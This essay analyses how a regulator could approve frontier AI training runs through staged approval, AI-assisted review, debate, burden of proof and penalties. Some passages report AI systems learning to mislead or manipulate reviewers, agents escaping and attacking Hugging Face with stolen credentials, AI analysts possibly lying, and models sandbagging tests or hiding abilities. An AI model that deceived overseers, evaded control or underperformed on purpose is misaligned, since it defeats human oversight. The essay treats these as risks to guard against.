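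The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had a weaker start. Congress provided up to $10 million in 2024 for its predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. In June 2026 Dean Ball wrote in *What Should Be Done* that CAISI had recently hired a director who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, and that senior officials had fired him within days. He added that the remaining staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the time the White House was deciding what to do about the newest models, and couldn't even talk to other agencies. Ball now works at OpenAI, which has an interest in how the government tests models, though he presented these views as his own.

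A regulator could quickly run out of people. For example, if a thorough review takes 20 specialists three months, then six developers that each file three applications a year would keep 90 specialists busy full-time. This is nearly the British institute's whole technical staff in 2025. ARI expects the same problem, and thinks a government can maintain deep expertise but probably can't examine every developer continuously on its own.

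Singer and colleagues say California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models. Their list of contributors shows how people move around this small field. One has since joined California's emergency services office, another has gone to Anthropic, and Ball, who advised them, has gone to OpenAI. ARI would restrict moves between examiners and the developers they examine. Such restrictions reduce examiners' temptation to please a future employer, but a long ban could discourage good specialists from becoming examiners.

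### Submissions written by AI

A developer can already use a model to redraft a plan, with little effort, until a stand-in reviewer approves it. Training a model on reviewers' reactions could make this problem worse, because the model may learn to produce whatever wins approval.

Jiaxin Wen and colleagues demonstrated this risk in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly. The researchers gave people a few minutes to judge each answer a model gave about a long text and each computer program it wrote. After the training, people approved more of the model's work, but the work was no more accurate. The share of incorrect work that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points for the answers and 18 for the programs. Although nobody had told the model to mislead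 people, it had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write programs that passed simple tests but were hard to read.

These were small models, and a regulator would have weeks instead of minutes. But the regulator's document would be much longer, and nobody would have an answer key for it.

Later work suggests that the most easily manipulated reviewers matter more than the average one. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Marcus Williams and colleagues trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of the users were easy to manipulate, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others properly. A model trained on a regulator's past decisions might learn which officials accept weak arguments. Kaiqu Liang and colleagues tried a remedy in *RLHS* (2025). Their evaluators judged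 a model's advice after seeing its simulated consequences, and models trained on these judgements misled people less. A regulator can wait for test results before it responds to a persuasive draft, though it can't wait to see whether a catastrophe happens.

In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues from the UK AI Security Institute and Oxford reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Getting someone to donate is different from convincing an engineer who can order a test. Still, the result is a good reason to base decisions on records and tests as much as possible, and to be careful about meetings in which an applicant's AI system can answer every objection immediately.

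A ban on AI-written submissions would be almost impossible to enforce and would deprive honest applicants of a useful tool. The regulator could instead require applicants to disclose which models they used and whether they trained any of them on reviewers' decisions.

### The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack

Reviewers will need AI too, if only because AI agents produce so much material. Two METR researchers and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August 2026, trying to understand what the agents that attacked Hugging Face had done and why. They had about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. In *Humans can’t fight AI with AI*, Albergotti (2026) estimated that the transcripts alone were as long as about 10,000 novels. At eight hours a novel, one person would need about 40 working years to read them.

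The investigators therefore relied heavily on agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. These agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, and METR reported several kinds of error in their work. One agent overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart. Another made up differences between two sets of transcripts. The investigating agents also often described events too much from the viewpoint of the agents under investigation. One failed to make clear that an attacker's use of stolen credentials was malicious. A second agent, asked to review that description, suggested that the first had overstated the problem, partly because the other attackers had approved of the plan.

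METR could not rule out that its AI analysts had lied, and about 5% of the agents in the attack were running on the same model as the analysts. METR thought a competent human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of their errors. But without AI, the investigators could not have done a similar inquiry in the time they had.

Checking the agents' work was difficult because a single message often made no sense without its context. The most convincing checks were narrow ones with a definite answer. The investigators drew 100 messages at random and tried to trace each to the agent that wrote it, to find out whether they had most of the relevant transcripts. They concluded that the agents in their collection had written well over 95% of the relevant messages. They also compared their reconstructed times for the agents' actions with 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

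Greenblatt, who did most of the transcript analysis, said that the team checked the most important claims by hand but missed key parts of the story until its third visit. This was partly because of the AI analysts, but the team also had only about 285 transcripts for its first two visits, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Better AI analysts could not have described events missing from those transcripts. OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts from a broader search, including some from the first set.

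Greenblatt thinks incidents are becoming harder to understand faster than AI is getting better at explaining them. Albergotti sees the inquiry as a test of using AI against AI that "came up short". This seems a little harsh, since the investigators did establish the main course of events, but a regulator deciding whether to approve a run needs more than that. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) found that AI agents did well on engineering tasks where progress was easy to verify, and significantly worse where they needed strategic judgement or had to anticipate an adversary. This suggests that a regulator could use agents to recalculate scores and search logs, but should be wary of asking them whether an applicant is hiding something.

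### Debate and paired critics

Another way to use AI is to have two models argue for opposite answers while a person judges. This should help if exposing a false claim is easier than defending it. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Akbir Khan and colleagues had models debate questions about a text that the judges could not read. Human judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. Judges became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive, which is encouraging for a regulator that expects persuasive submissions.

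Zachary Kenton and colleagues tested debate on a wider range of tasks, with weaker AI models as judges, in *On Scalable Oversight with Weak LLMs Judging Strong LLMs* (2024). Debate worked better than a single adviser arguing for an assigned answer. Compared with a judge answering alone, debate helped mainly when the debaters had information that the judge lacked. A regulator is in that position when judging some claims, such as what happened in past training runs, but not when nobody knows the answer, as with the cyber forecast.

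*Confirmation Bias: A Challenge for Scalable Oversight* (Recchia et al., 2025) studied people in a situation closer to a reviewer's. Participants checked answers from an AI system that they knew was usually right. Showing them arguments for both possible answers did not improve their accuracy overall, but it did help when the system was wrong. A regulator that fears false approvals more than false refusals might still use this method, because it helps when the submission is wrong. In a second experiment, participants who researched the question online became more confident in the system's answers, even when those answers were incorrect.

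A critic that only looks for faults is simpler than a debate. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), OpenAI researchers led by Nat McAleese trained a model to criticise computer code. It caught more bugs than human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. People working with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer false ones.

All these experiments used questions with known answers, which let the researchers score the judges. A safety argument can also be so long that the opposing model has high confidence that it contains a mistake but can't locate it. If the judge then rules for the side that has answered every specific objection, the applicant has a reason to make its argument longer.

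### Why related models miss the same faults

Two models from one developer may have learned from much the same text and human ratings, in which case they are likely to find the same reasoning errors plausible. Models from different companies are not fully independent either, because they also share much of their training text. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) found that, on one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. More accurate models had especially similar errors, even across companies. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel et al., 2025) found that AI judges also give higher scores to models that resemble them.

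An AI reviewer is less useful than its test results suggest if it tends to miss the same faults as the applicant's model. Suppose the applicant's model misses 20% of the faults in a draft plan, and the applicant corrects the rest before filing. The regulator's model also misses 20% of faults in general. If the two models' errors were independent, 4% of the original faults would escape both. But if the regulator's model misses 60% of the faults that the applicant's model missed, 12% escape both. Those missed by the applicant's model are the only faults left in the filed plan, so the regulator's model has a miss rate of 60% on it instead of 20%.

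The regulator can estimate how well its model finds flaws that the applicant's model missed by testing it on practice plans the applicant's model has already corrected. It should choose the reviewing model that does this best, even if another model has better overall scores. The main reason to keep people in the process is that their blind spots are more likely to differ from the model's.

### A protocol for the invented run

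For the invented application, a regulator could combine these methods as follows. The numbers are illustrative.

1. The regulator appoints one of its own staff to lead the review and draws outside assessors by lot from those with the right skills and no recent work for the applicant. A levy on all developers pays them a fixed fee.
2. Two reviewers read the filing and write down a provisional judgement on each of the four claims before they see anything an AI model has written about it.
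3. Staff search the filing for hidden text that could act as an instruction to a reviewing model. They then give it to two models, neither from the applicant, which recalculate scores, compare the test log with machine records and search the transcripts. The models must link every finding to the exact passage that supports it.
4. Suppose the models search 50,000 transcripts and flag 400. People read all 400, plus 300 chosen at random from the rest. If those 300 contain no problem, up to 1% of the unflagged transcripts, or nearly 500, could still contain one.
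5. Before the search, someone outside the team hides 20 known problems among the transcripts. If the models find only 12, people read a larger sample.
6. A second team, with the same records and a different model, writes the strongest case it can for refusing the plan. It may order two tests of its own.
7. The applicant replies in writing and attaches a record for every new factual claim. The second team answers once.
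8. A named official makes the decision and explains, without delegating the explanation to a model, why each serious objection did or did not matter.

The second team should get a fixed fee, plus a bonus for each serious objection that an independent engineer upholds, even if the regulator goes on to approve the plan. A bonus paid only when the regulator refused a plan would give the team a reason to exaggerate. The engineer should reduce the bonus for objections that misquote the evidence. The regulator could also give the team an occasional practice plan that several experts consider safe. If the team claims to find a fatal flaw in every one of these, officials will soon stop taking its objections seriously.

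The applicant won't want its secrets to reach a rival, so a regulator using other developers' models would have to run them on its own computers, under contracts that keep those developers from seeing the filings. If no rival agreed, the regulator could use a model released for anyone to run. That model might be less capable than the applicant's, and people would then have to check more of its work.

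## Approving in stages, penalising false statements, or refusing

Once the tests and written arguments are complete, a named official has to approve the plan, approve part of it or refuse it. The official will still have doubts, and needs to know how much doubt is acceptable.

### How much confidence an approval requires

Let p be the official's probability that the plan is safe enough, B the public benefit of approving a safe plan, and L the average loss from approving an unsafe one. A false refusal costs the public B. Approval is the better choice if

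p × B > (1 − p) × L, or p > L / (B + L).

Suppose that B is $5 billion and L is $495 billion. The official then needs to be 99% confident that the plan is safe before approving it. L is an average over unsafe plans, most of which may do no harm, so $495 billion could represent a 5% chance of losing $9.9 trillion. An official who is 95% confident in each of the applicant's four claims, but only 81% confident that all of them hold, would have to refuse.

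Nobody can measure L for frontier AI, so officials can't use the formula to make the decision. Two officials can still use it to find out whether they disagree about the evidence or about how bad a mistake would be.

A refusal is also rarely final. If the developer could return in three months with evidence that settled the matter, refusing a safe plan now would only delay it by three months. If that delay costs the public $500 million, the required confidence rises to 99.9%, because refusing a safe plan now does less harm while a false approval is as bad as before. But if officials can withdraw an approval before the harm occurs, L is smaller and they can approve with less confidence.

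The burden of proof determines the outcome when the evidence is inconclusive. Under approval regulation the developer bears it, so 81% confidence that a plan is safe leads to a refusal if the standard is 99%. If the government instead had to show that the plan was more likely than not to be unsafe, the run would go ahead, because the probability on the same evidence is 19%.

### Who pays for evidence and who may stop collecting it

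The official's standard also affects how much evidence the official receives. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models a firm that pays for research into its own product and gains a fixed amount from approval, whether or not the product is good. A regulator gains from approving a good product and loses from approving a bad one. Both see every result, and the research continues until their shared confidence in the product reaches the approval standard or falls so low that the firm gives up.

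They compare three arrangements, which they relate to stages in the history of American drug regulation:

- The firm may apply only once, and the regulator has to decide on the evidence it has. The firm stops its research as soon as the regulator would just break even by approving.
- The regulator may always ask for more evidence. It doesn't pay for the research, so it asks for more than it needs to break even. The firm now has further to go and gives up sooner after bad results.
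- The regulator commits to a standard at the start. It chooses a lower standard than it would insist on in the second arrangement, because this persuades firms to keep going. Both sides do better than in the second arrangement.

On average, new evidence should leave an honest belief unchanged. So if confidence starts at q, the firm gives up when it falls to s, and the regulator approves when it reaches S, the chance of approval is (q − s) / (S − s). Suppose again that 30 of every 100 plans are safe and that a false approval does nine times as much harm as a correct one does good. The table uses invented standards, and its last column counts each safe approval as 1 and each unsafe one as −9.

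| Arrangement | Firm gives up at | Regulator approves at | Safe plans approved | Unsafe plans approved | Safe plans abandoned | Regulator's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One application only | 10% | 90% | 22.5 | 2.5 | 7.5 | 0 |
| Regulator may always ask for more | 20% | 98% | 12.6 | 0.3 | 17.4 | 10.3 |
| Regulator commits in advance | 12% | 96% | 20.6 | 0.9 | 9.4 | 12.9 |

If research were free and delay harmless, committing in advance would eliminate both kinds of error. But when research is expensive or delay does harm, Henry and Ottaviani find that society often does best under the first arrangement, which favours the firm most. The firm abandons fewer good products, and a regulator that ignores the firm's profits no longer holds back products worth having.

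This is a weaker argument for leniency in AI than in medicine. Henry and Ottaviani measure social welfare by adding the firm's gain to the regulator's. If the invented applicant gains $2 billion from approval, including that sum lowers the required confidence only from 99% to 98.6%, because the possible loss is much larger. Their conclusions also depend on the regulator seeing the research. They add that the outcome would be the same if the firm kept its results private, provided it could prove whatever it disclosed and the regulator knew how long the research had lasted. An AI regulator is in that position only if it has a complete log of tests.

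The model supports publishing the pass marks before testing begins, and suggests that the regulator should pay for some decisive tests so that a developer doesn't abandon a safe plan to save money. Henry and Ottaviani also cite McClellan's result that a regulator can get a firm to do more research by lowering its standard after bad news, as far as its break-even point. This is less suitable for AI, because the regulator would be most lenient towards the frontier-model plans that looked worst.

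### When the reviewer runs out of time

A regulator may not reach a conclusion by its deadline. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposes a federal framework in which CAISI would evaluate the most capable models before public release and recommend safeguards, but could not block a release. If CAISI did not finish in time, for example because it lacked staff or equipment, the developer could release the model "without penalty". OpenAI wants to avoid a single gatekeeper and to protect iterative deployment, in which a company releases a series of versions and learns from each.

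Khan objects that this rule is weakest when the regulator is overloaded. Suppose a regulator with 60 specialists receives 18 applications in a year, and each takes 20 specialists three months to review. It can review only 12 of them. If the other six are approved by default, and the regulator wrongly approves 5% of the unsafe plans it reviews, an unsafe plan has a 37% chance of approval. Developers could make overload more likely by filing at the same time or by attaching millions of transcripts.

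If silence meant refusal, an agency could block any project by ignoring it. Khan suggests a time-limited extension instead, or funding that grows with the number of evaluations. For the invented run, the review period could pause while the regulator waited for records from the applicant. At the deadline, the regulator could extend the review once, by 30 days, if it named the claims it had not yet checked. It would then have to approve the plan, approve a smaller part of it, or refuse it with reasons that a court could review.

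### Requiring proof of imminent danger

Anthropic's draft bill would make the government justify blocking a model. According to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*, officials could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent danger of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or the model evading its developer's control. An outside evaluator who found such a danger would have 72 hours to tell the Commerce Department, which would then have to ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other agency could halt the model's development, release or internal use.

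The harm threshold is not unusual. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* found that all current US bills define a catastrophe as more than 50 to 100 deaths or more than $1 billion in damage. The requirements for imminent harm and a judge's order limit the government more than the threshold does.

The events of June 2026 are a good argument for involving a judge. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that Anthropic cut off access to two of its models on 12 June because of US export controls and restored it on 1 July, the day after the government lifted them. LawAI, a legal research institute, called the decision to impose the controls an abrupt, de facto licensing regime. It took no position on whether they were wise, since that depended on how serious the underlying vulnerability was. A judge could have asked for evidence of how serious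 it was.

Requiring imminence is harder to defend. A training run may be dangerous because of the model it will produce in three months, and the developer may have lost control by the time the danger is imminent. The framework Anthropic published in June was broader. Quartz (2026) reported that it would let the government block or delay releases that posed catastrophic risks, and The Next Web's *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* quoted its test as a "significant risk of catastrophic harm". A 10% chance of catastrophe next year would surely meet that test, but the catastrophe would not be imminent. A company spokesperson nevertheless said that the bill represents the June proposals, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s proposed AI safety bill*.

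Legislators could keep a judge's review but drop the requirement that the danger be imminent. Officials would suspend a run first, and a judge would hear the developer's appeal within days. A mistaken suspension would delay the developer only briefly, and the state would not have to prove its case while the danger grew. Anthropic may well resist this. Sources told Punchbowl that the company had objected to a Senate bill's provision giving the Commerce Department an ongoing injunction power, according to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D)*.

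### Approving the run in stages

An official who can't justify approving a whole training run may be able to justify approving a tenth of it. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) recommends formal checkpoints where a project needs a new safety case before it may continue, and where a separate team estimates the probability of catastrophe. *What information should be shared with whom “before and during training”?* (2025) lists what companies could report, including how they will monitor a model during training so that they continue developing it only while the remaining risk is below their thresholds.

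Suppose the invented run needs 10^27 operations, ten times as many as the applicant's largest earlier model. The regulator could proceed as follows:

1. It permits the first 10^26 operations, and this permission expires when the applicant has used them.
2. The applicant pauses the run. Assessors give the saved version undisclosed hacking tasks, read a random sample of rewarded attempts and stage attacks on the monitoring.
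3. The regulator compares the results with the predictions the applicant registered for this stage.
4. If they match, it permits the run to continue to 3 × 10^26 operations, where everyone repeats the process before the final stage. If they don't, the run stays paused until the applicant has explained the difference and filed new predictions.

Because permission expires automatically, the applicant keeps the burden of proof, and an undecided official doesn't have to find grounds for stopping the run.

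The early stages can also show which of the two forecasts for the hacking tasks is right. One forecast extends a straight line through the smaller models' results and gives seven of 40 tasks for the finished model. The other assumes that every task requires five successful steps and gives about 13, which is over the limit of 12.

| Share of the run completed | Straight-line forecast | Five-step forecast |
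|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 of 40 | 7 of 40 |
| 30% | 6 of 40 | 9 of 40 |
| 100% | 7 of 40 | 13 of 40 |

Forty tasks are too few to show the difference reliably. If the regulator halts the run whenever the model solves nine or more at the 30% stage, it will wrongly halt about 13% of runs that follow the straight line and correctly halt only about 60% of those that follow the five-step forecast. With 400 independent tasks of the same difficulty and a limit of 77, it would wrongly halt about 1% and correctly halt about 98%. Writing 400 good tasks is expensive, but probably cheaper than halting a run by mistake.

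A result far below the forecast also needs an explanation. If the applicant predicted that the model would solve five tasks and it solved none, the tools may have failed or the model may have deliberately underperformed. In either case, the applicant doesn't understand its model as well as it claimed.

Pausing training during each test keeps the model from advancing beyond the version being tested. If a 100-day run continued at a steady speed during a two-week test that began at the 30% mark, the model would be 44% complete before anyone saw the results. Pausing for two such tests would lengthen the run by four weeks, although the applicant could use its computers for other permitted work in the meantime.

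Stages don't help if a dangerous ability appears and causes harm within a single stage, or if a model hides it during the tests. Officials may also find it harder to refuse as the run goes on, because the applicant will have spent more. The regulator should therefore schedule most checks early in the run and set the halt values before it begins. It should also decide in advance who may use the saved versions of the model after a halt, because somebody could still copy and use them.

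### Changing a plan after approval

A developer may find a better method halfway through a run, or may find that a promise has become hard to keep. Anthropic's experience with its own rules shows why a regulator needs terms for changing an approved plan. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary document on how it handles dangerous capabilities, included a pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Anthropic dropped the pledge when it rewrote the policy in February 2026, a change Semafor reported under the headline *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. The company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. It reasoned that if careful developers stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

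This is a serious argument, and Anthropic made the change openly. But a promise to stop is most useful when a company has strong reasons not to stop, and competition is the most predictable of those reasons. A company that can rewrite its own policy can therefore withdraw a promise just as it begins to matter. California can fine a company for breaking its published framework, but the company can avoid breaking the framework by changing it first.

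Approval regulation would address part of Anthropic's argument, since domestic competitors would need approval too, though developers in other countries might not. But a competitor's progress doesn't make the applicant's own run safer. If the government wants to accept more risk to keep up with a foreign rival, a public official should make that decision and record it as such.

The regulator could let a developer add safeguards without prior approval, as long as it reports them. To weaken a safeguard, raise a halt value or give the model new tools, the developer would have to apply and keep to the existing terms until the regulator agreed. Reviewers should compare each request with the plan they originally approved as well as the latest version, because ten changes that each raise the risk by 10% multiply it by about 2.6, even though none looks important alone.

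### Incidents, whistleblowers and revocation

After approval, the regulator still needs to find out if a claim turns out to be false. Laws on incident reporting often don't clearly define an incident. Khan gives the example of a 2022 US law on cyber incidents, which still had no settled definition of a reportable incident four years later. OpenAI's blueprint would cover incidents "involving deployed models", which might leave out an escape during internal testing, such as the one that led to the attack on Hugging Face.

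An approved plan makes it easier to define what a developer must report. The developer has already stated what it expects, so it can report any event that contradicts a claim, meets a halt criterion or shows that a safeguard didn't work as described. If the invented applicant's staff take 14 minutes to stop a real attack, they have to report it even if nobody was hurt. Khan points out that reports need a deadline, a named recipient and rules on confidentiality. Models that anyone can download would need a different scheme, because a developer can't observe what users do with their own copies.

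Employees may know that a claim is false long before an incident proves it. Anthropic endorsed SB 53 partly because the law protects staff who report violations or specific and substantial dangers to the public. Khan thinks such protection is easy to legislate, because older statutes offer tested templates, but warns that an undefined term such as "severe risk" leaves employees unsure whether the law covers them. With a written plan, the law could protect anyone who reports in good faith that a statement in an approved filing is false or that the developer has broken a condition, without having to prove that the risk was severe.

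The regulator should be able to revoke an approval on the same grounds. Anthropic's withdrawal of two models in June shows that a developer can cut off access to models it runs on its own computers. Revocation comes too late once someone has copied a model or the developer has released it for download, so the regulator has reason to demand more confidence before it permits copying or release.

### How large a penalty would have to be

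Without penalties, a false-approval rate of 5% makes an unsafe plan well worth submitting. Let a be that rate, R the reward from approval, c the cost of applying, d the chance that someone later detects the deception and F the penalty. The developer loses money on average if

a × (R − d × F) < c, or F > (R − c/a) / d.

With a 5% false-approval rate, a $2 billion reward, a $20 million cost and a 50% chance of detection, the penalty has to exceed

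($2 billion − $400 million) / 0.5 = $3.2 billion.

If the chance of detection is only 10%, the penalty has to exceed $16 billion. If whistleblowers raise that chance to 80%, $2 billion is enough. Revoking approval also reduces the necessary penalty, from $3.2 billion to $2.2 billion if the developer loses half of its reward when it is caught.

Current fines are much smaller. SB 53 allows up to $1 million per violation, so California would have to prove 3,200 violations to reach $3.2 billion. The EU AI Act caps fines on providers of general-purpose models at 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The cap reaches $3.2 billion only for a company with turnover of about $107 billion or more. A developer with turnover of $50 billion would risk at most $1.5 billion, which would not deter it in this example even if detection were certain. Anthropic's June framework would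 also tie penalties to global revenue and increase them for repeated violations, according to The Next Web.

Larger fines would still fail against the worst harms, because a company can't lose more than it owns. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion considers a run that offers a $2 billion reward but has a 1% chance of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but even if a court made the developer pay everything it had, its own expected loss would be at most $1 billion, so it would gain on average by going ahead. Payment also doesn't undo irreparable harm, and in the most extreme case nobody would be left to sue. Khan makes the point about irreparable harm in relation to OpenAI's blueprint, which relies partly on liability after the event.

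The state should therefore punish a false statement when it finds one, even if no harm has followed. It can also use penalties other than fines. Barring a developer from two later training runs worth $2 billion each would cost it $4 billion. Someone who signs a filing knowing it is false could face prison, a penalty the company can't take on for them. Tom's Hardware reports that Senator Sanders has proposed 20-year prison terms for a different offence, developing superintelligence. Penalties should be much lower for developers that promptly report their own errors, or staff will have a reason to hide them.

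Penalties make lying less attractive, but reviewers still have to find honest mistakes.

### When nobody can tell whether the plan is safe

Suppose that after every available test, half the reviewers put the probability that the invented plan is safe at 95% and the other half put it at 40%. Nobody can think of an experiment on existing models that would settle the disagreement.

Some people would proceed by small steps and learn from each. Their best argument is that research on weak models may never answer questions about strong ones. Closely monitoring a slightly stronger model would provide evidence that further discussion could not. Engineers have improved many technologies by building them, watching them fail and correcting the faults.

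But small steps are a good policy only while there is a specific reason to think that people could see and survive the next failure. A model that conceals its behaviour would make each step look successful. Small risks also add up. If each step carries an independent 1% chance of irreversible catastrophe, the chance of at least one in 50 steps is about 39%.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares would refuse approval. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they argue that developers train AI systems without understanding what goals the systems acquire, and that a mistake with a superhuman system would kill everyone, leaving no chance to try again. If they are right, L is so large that no plausible benefit could justify approving a plan on divided evidence. The pause in the Sanders-Casar bill would also make waiting the default, though it would end once a new agency had set rules.

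A regulator that refuses a plan needs a condition for ending the refusal, but it is hard to say what scientific result would be enough. Some of the necessary research may require stronger models. A refusal by one country might also leave the work to developers elsewhere, which is why Yudkowsky and Soares want an international ban. These drawbacks of refusal are not evidence that the plan is safe. A regulator could reduce the drawbacks by stating which claims it considers unproven and funding research on those claims.

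### Opening research to everyone or limiting hardware

*AI 2040: Plan A*, which the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, offers another way to deal with reviewers who can't agree. The project recommends the scenario but does not predict it. In the scenario, action by the American and Chinese governments delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040, according to the project's announcement, *AI 2040*. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the central agreement as a "verified slowdown" among companies in several countries. Rodriguez and Cox summarise the aim as roughly a decade of slower, more transparent development.

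The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan* would open the review of research to almost everyone. In its preferred version, companies would train models only in monitored data centres and log nearly all of their code, experiments and models' written reasoning. Anyone could request material from the logs, buy computing time in the data centres and run experiments on partly trained models. The models would stay inside, and a limit of about one megabyte per second on outgoing data would make them hard to steal. Governments would still decide which capabilities were too dangerous, which algorithms to ban and which research was worth its risks.

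The writers want this openness because a few officials would otherwise depend on experts employed by the companies they regulate. Rival companies could check one another, but would share an interest in avoiding rules for the whole industry. With public access, academics and other outsiders could also look for flaws in a safety case. A developer could not predict which analyses they would run, so it would find them harder to outwit than a small team of overstretched auditors. The writers estimate, very roughly, that 67% of algorithmic advances would leak to secret projects with this openness, compared with 14% under the tightest security they consider. They accept this because they worry more about bad regulation than about secret projects.

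A critic in an online discussion of the plan doubts that governments could act on what the public found. The critic imagines an Indian company that publishes a vague paper about a training dataset, which a lenient Indian regulator has approved. Academics notice that the model seems subtly smarter and write to the American regulator. That agency has only 200 staff, because it started small and can't easily more than double in size each year. Fifty of them joined over an ocean data centre that harms fish, and the agency is also dealing with complaints about biased and overly persuasive models. By the time it has talked to India, companies elsewhere have copied the method. Months later, tests suggest that models have become more inclined to scheme, and the president has to persuade other leaders to abandon a technique that everyone already uses. The critic expects such a system to at most halve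 the pace of progress.

The story is invented, but the problem is realistic. Thousands of outside reviewers can find more faults than 200 officials can, but they also send more complaints, and officials still have to decide which ones matter. AI could help to sort them, as the critic partly concedes. A more important weakness is that the burden of proof falls on those who want to ban a technique. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes a mechanism in which governments see one another's research, discuss anything they dislike and perhaps agree to ban it, so a new technique is allowed while they talk. If developers needed approval before using an unfamiliar technique in a large run, delay at the agency would hold up the technique instead of letting it spread, but there would be many more false refusals.

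The critic would prefer to control chips, chip factories and the machines that make chips, because they are physical objects. An inspector can count processors without judging whether a new algorithm is dangerous. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) similarly explains that regulators can track which companies are scaling up by following scarce resources such as computing power and energy. One participant in the discussion of *AI 2040* thinks that heavily restricting the supply of computing power could in many cases gain 15 to 30 years.

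Hardware limits become less effective as algorithms improve. Another participant expects researchers to discover a method efficient enough to produce superhuman AI on modest hardware. A third replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, in which case hardware limits would slow that progress too. Neither participant proves their claim. If the limits work, they allow more time for better research and leave fewer large runs to review, but an official can't use them to determine whether a run below the limit is safe.

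### The objection to licensing

Dean Ball objects that licensing is slow and concentrates power. Even a correct decision can come too late for the developer to recover the model's cost. Officials who decide on licences could also favour a friendly company or punish a critic. Khan adds that audits and evaluations could make it harder for start-ups to reach the frontier, since large companies can more easily afford them.

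Published standards, written reasons, deadlines and appeals would reduce these dangers without removing them. A regulator could also pay for a small company's review. But power can also become concentrated without licences. According to Axios, *AI 2040* proposes slowing development partly to reduce the danger of concentrated power in companies and countries. If a few developers can start any run they like, they alone decide how much risk everyone else must accept. Ball's objection is strongest against vague rules and for runs whose possible harm is limited, because harm from delay then makes up more of the total.

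For the invented run, the official should refuse permission for the whole run if the reviewers are divided. The official could permit the first tenth, since the applicant has already trained a model of that size, once the applicant has shown that its readers recognise deception and that its barriers hold. But the new training tasks might produce a more dangerous model than the earlier one with the same amount of computing power. If the applicant can't give a good reason to expect that a failure in the first stage would be visible and limited, the official should refuse that stage too.
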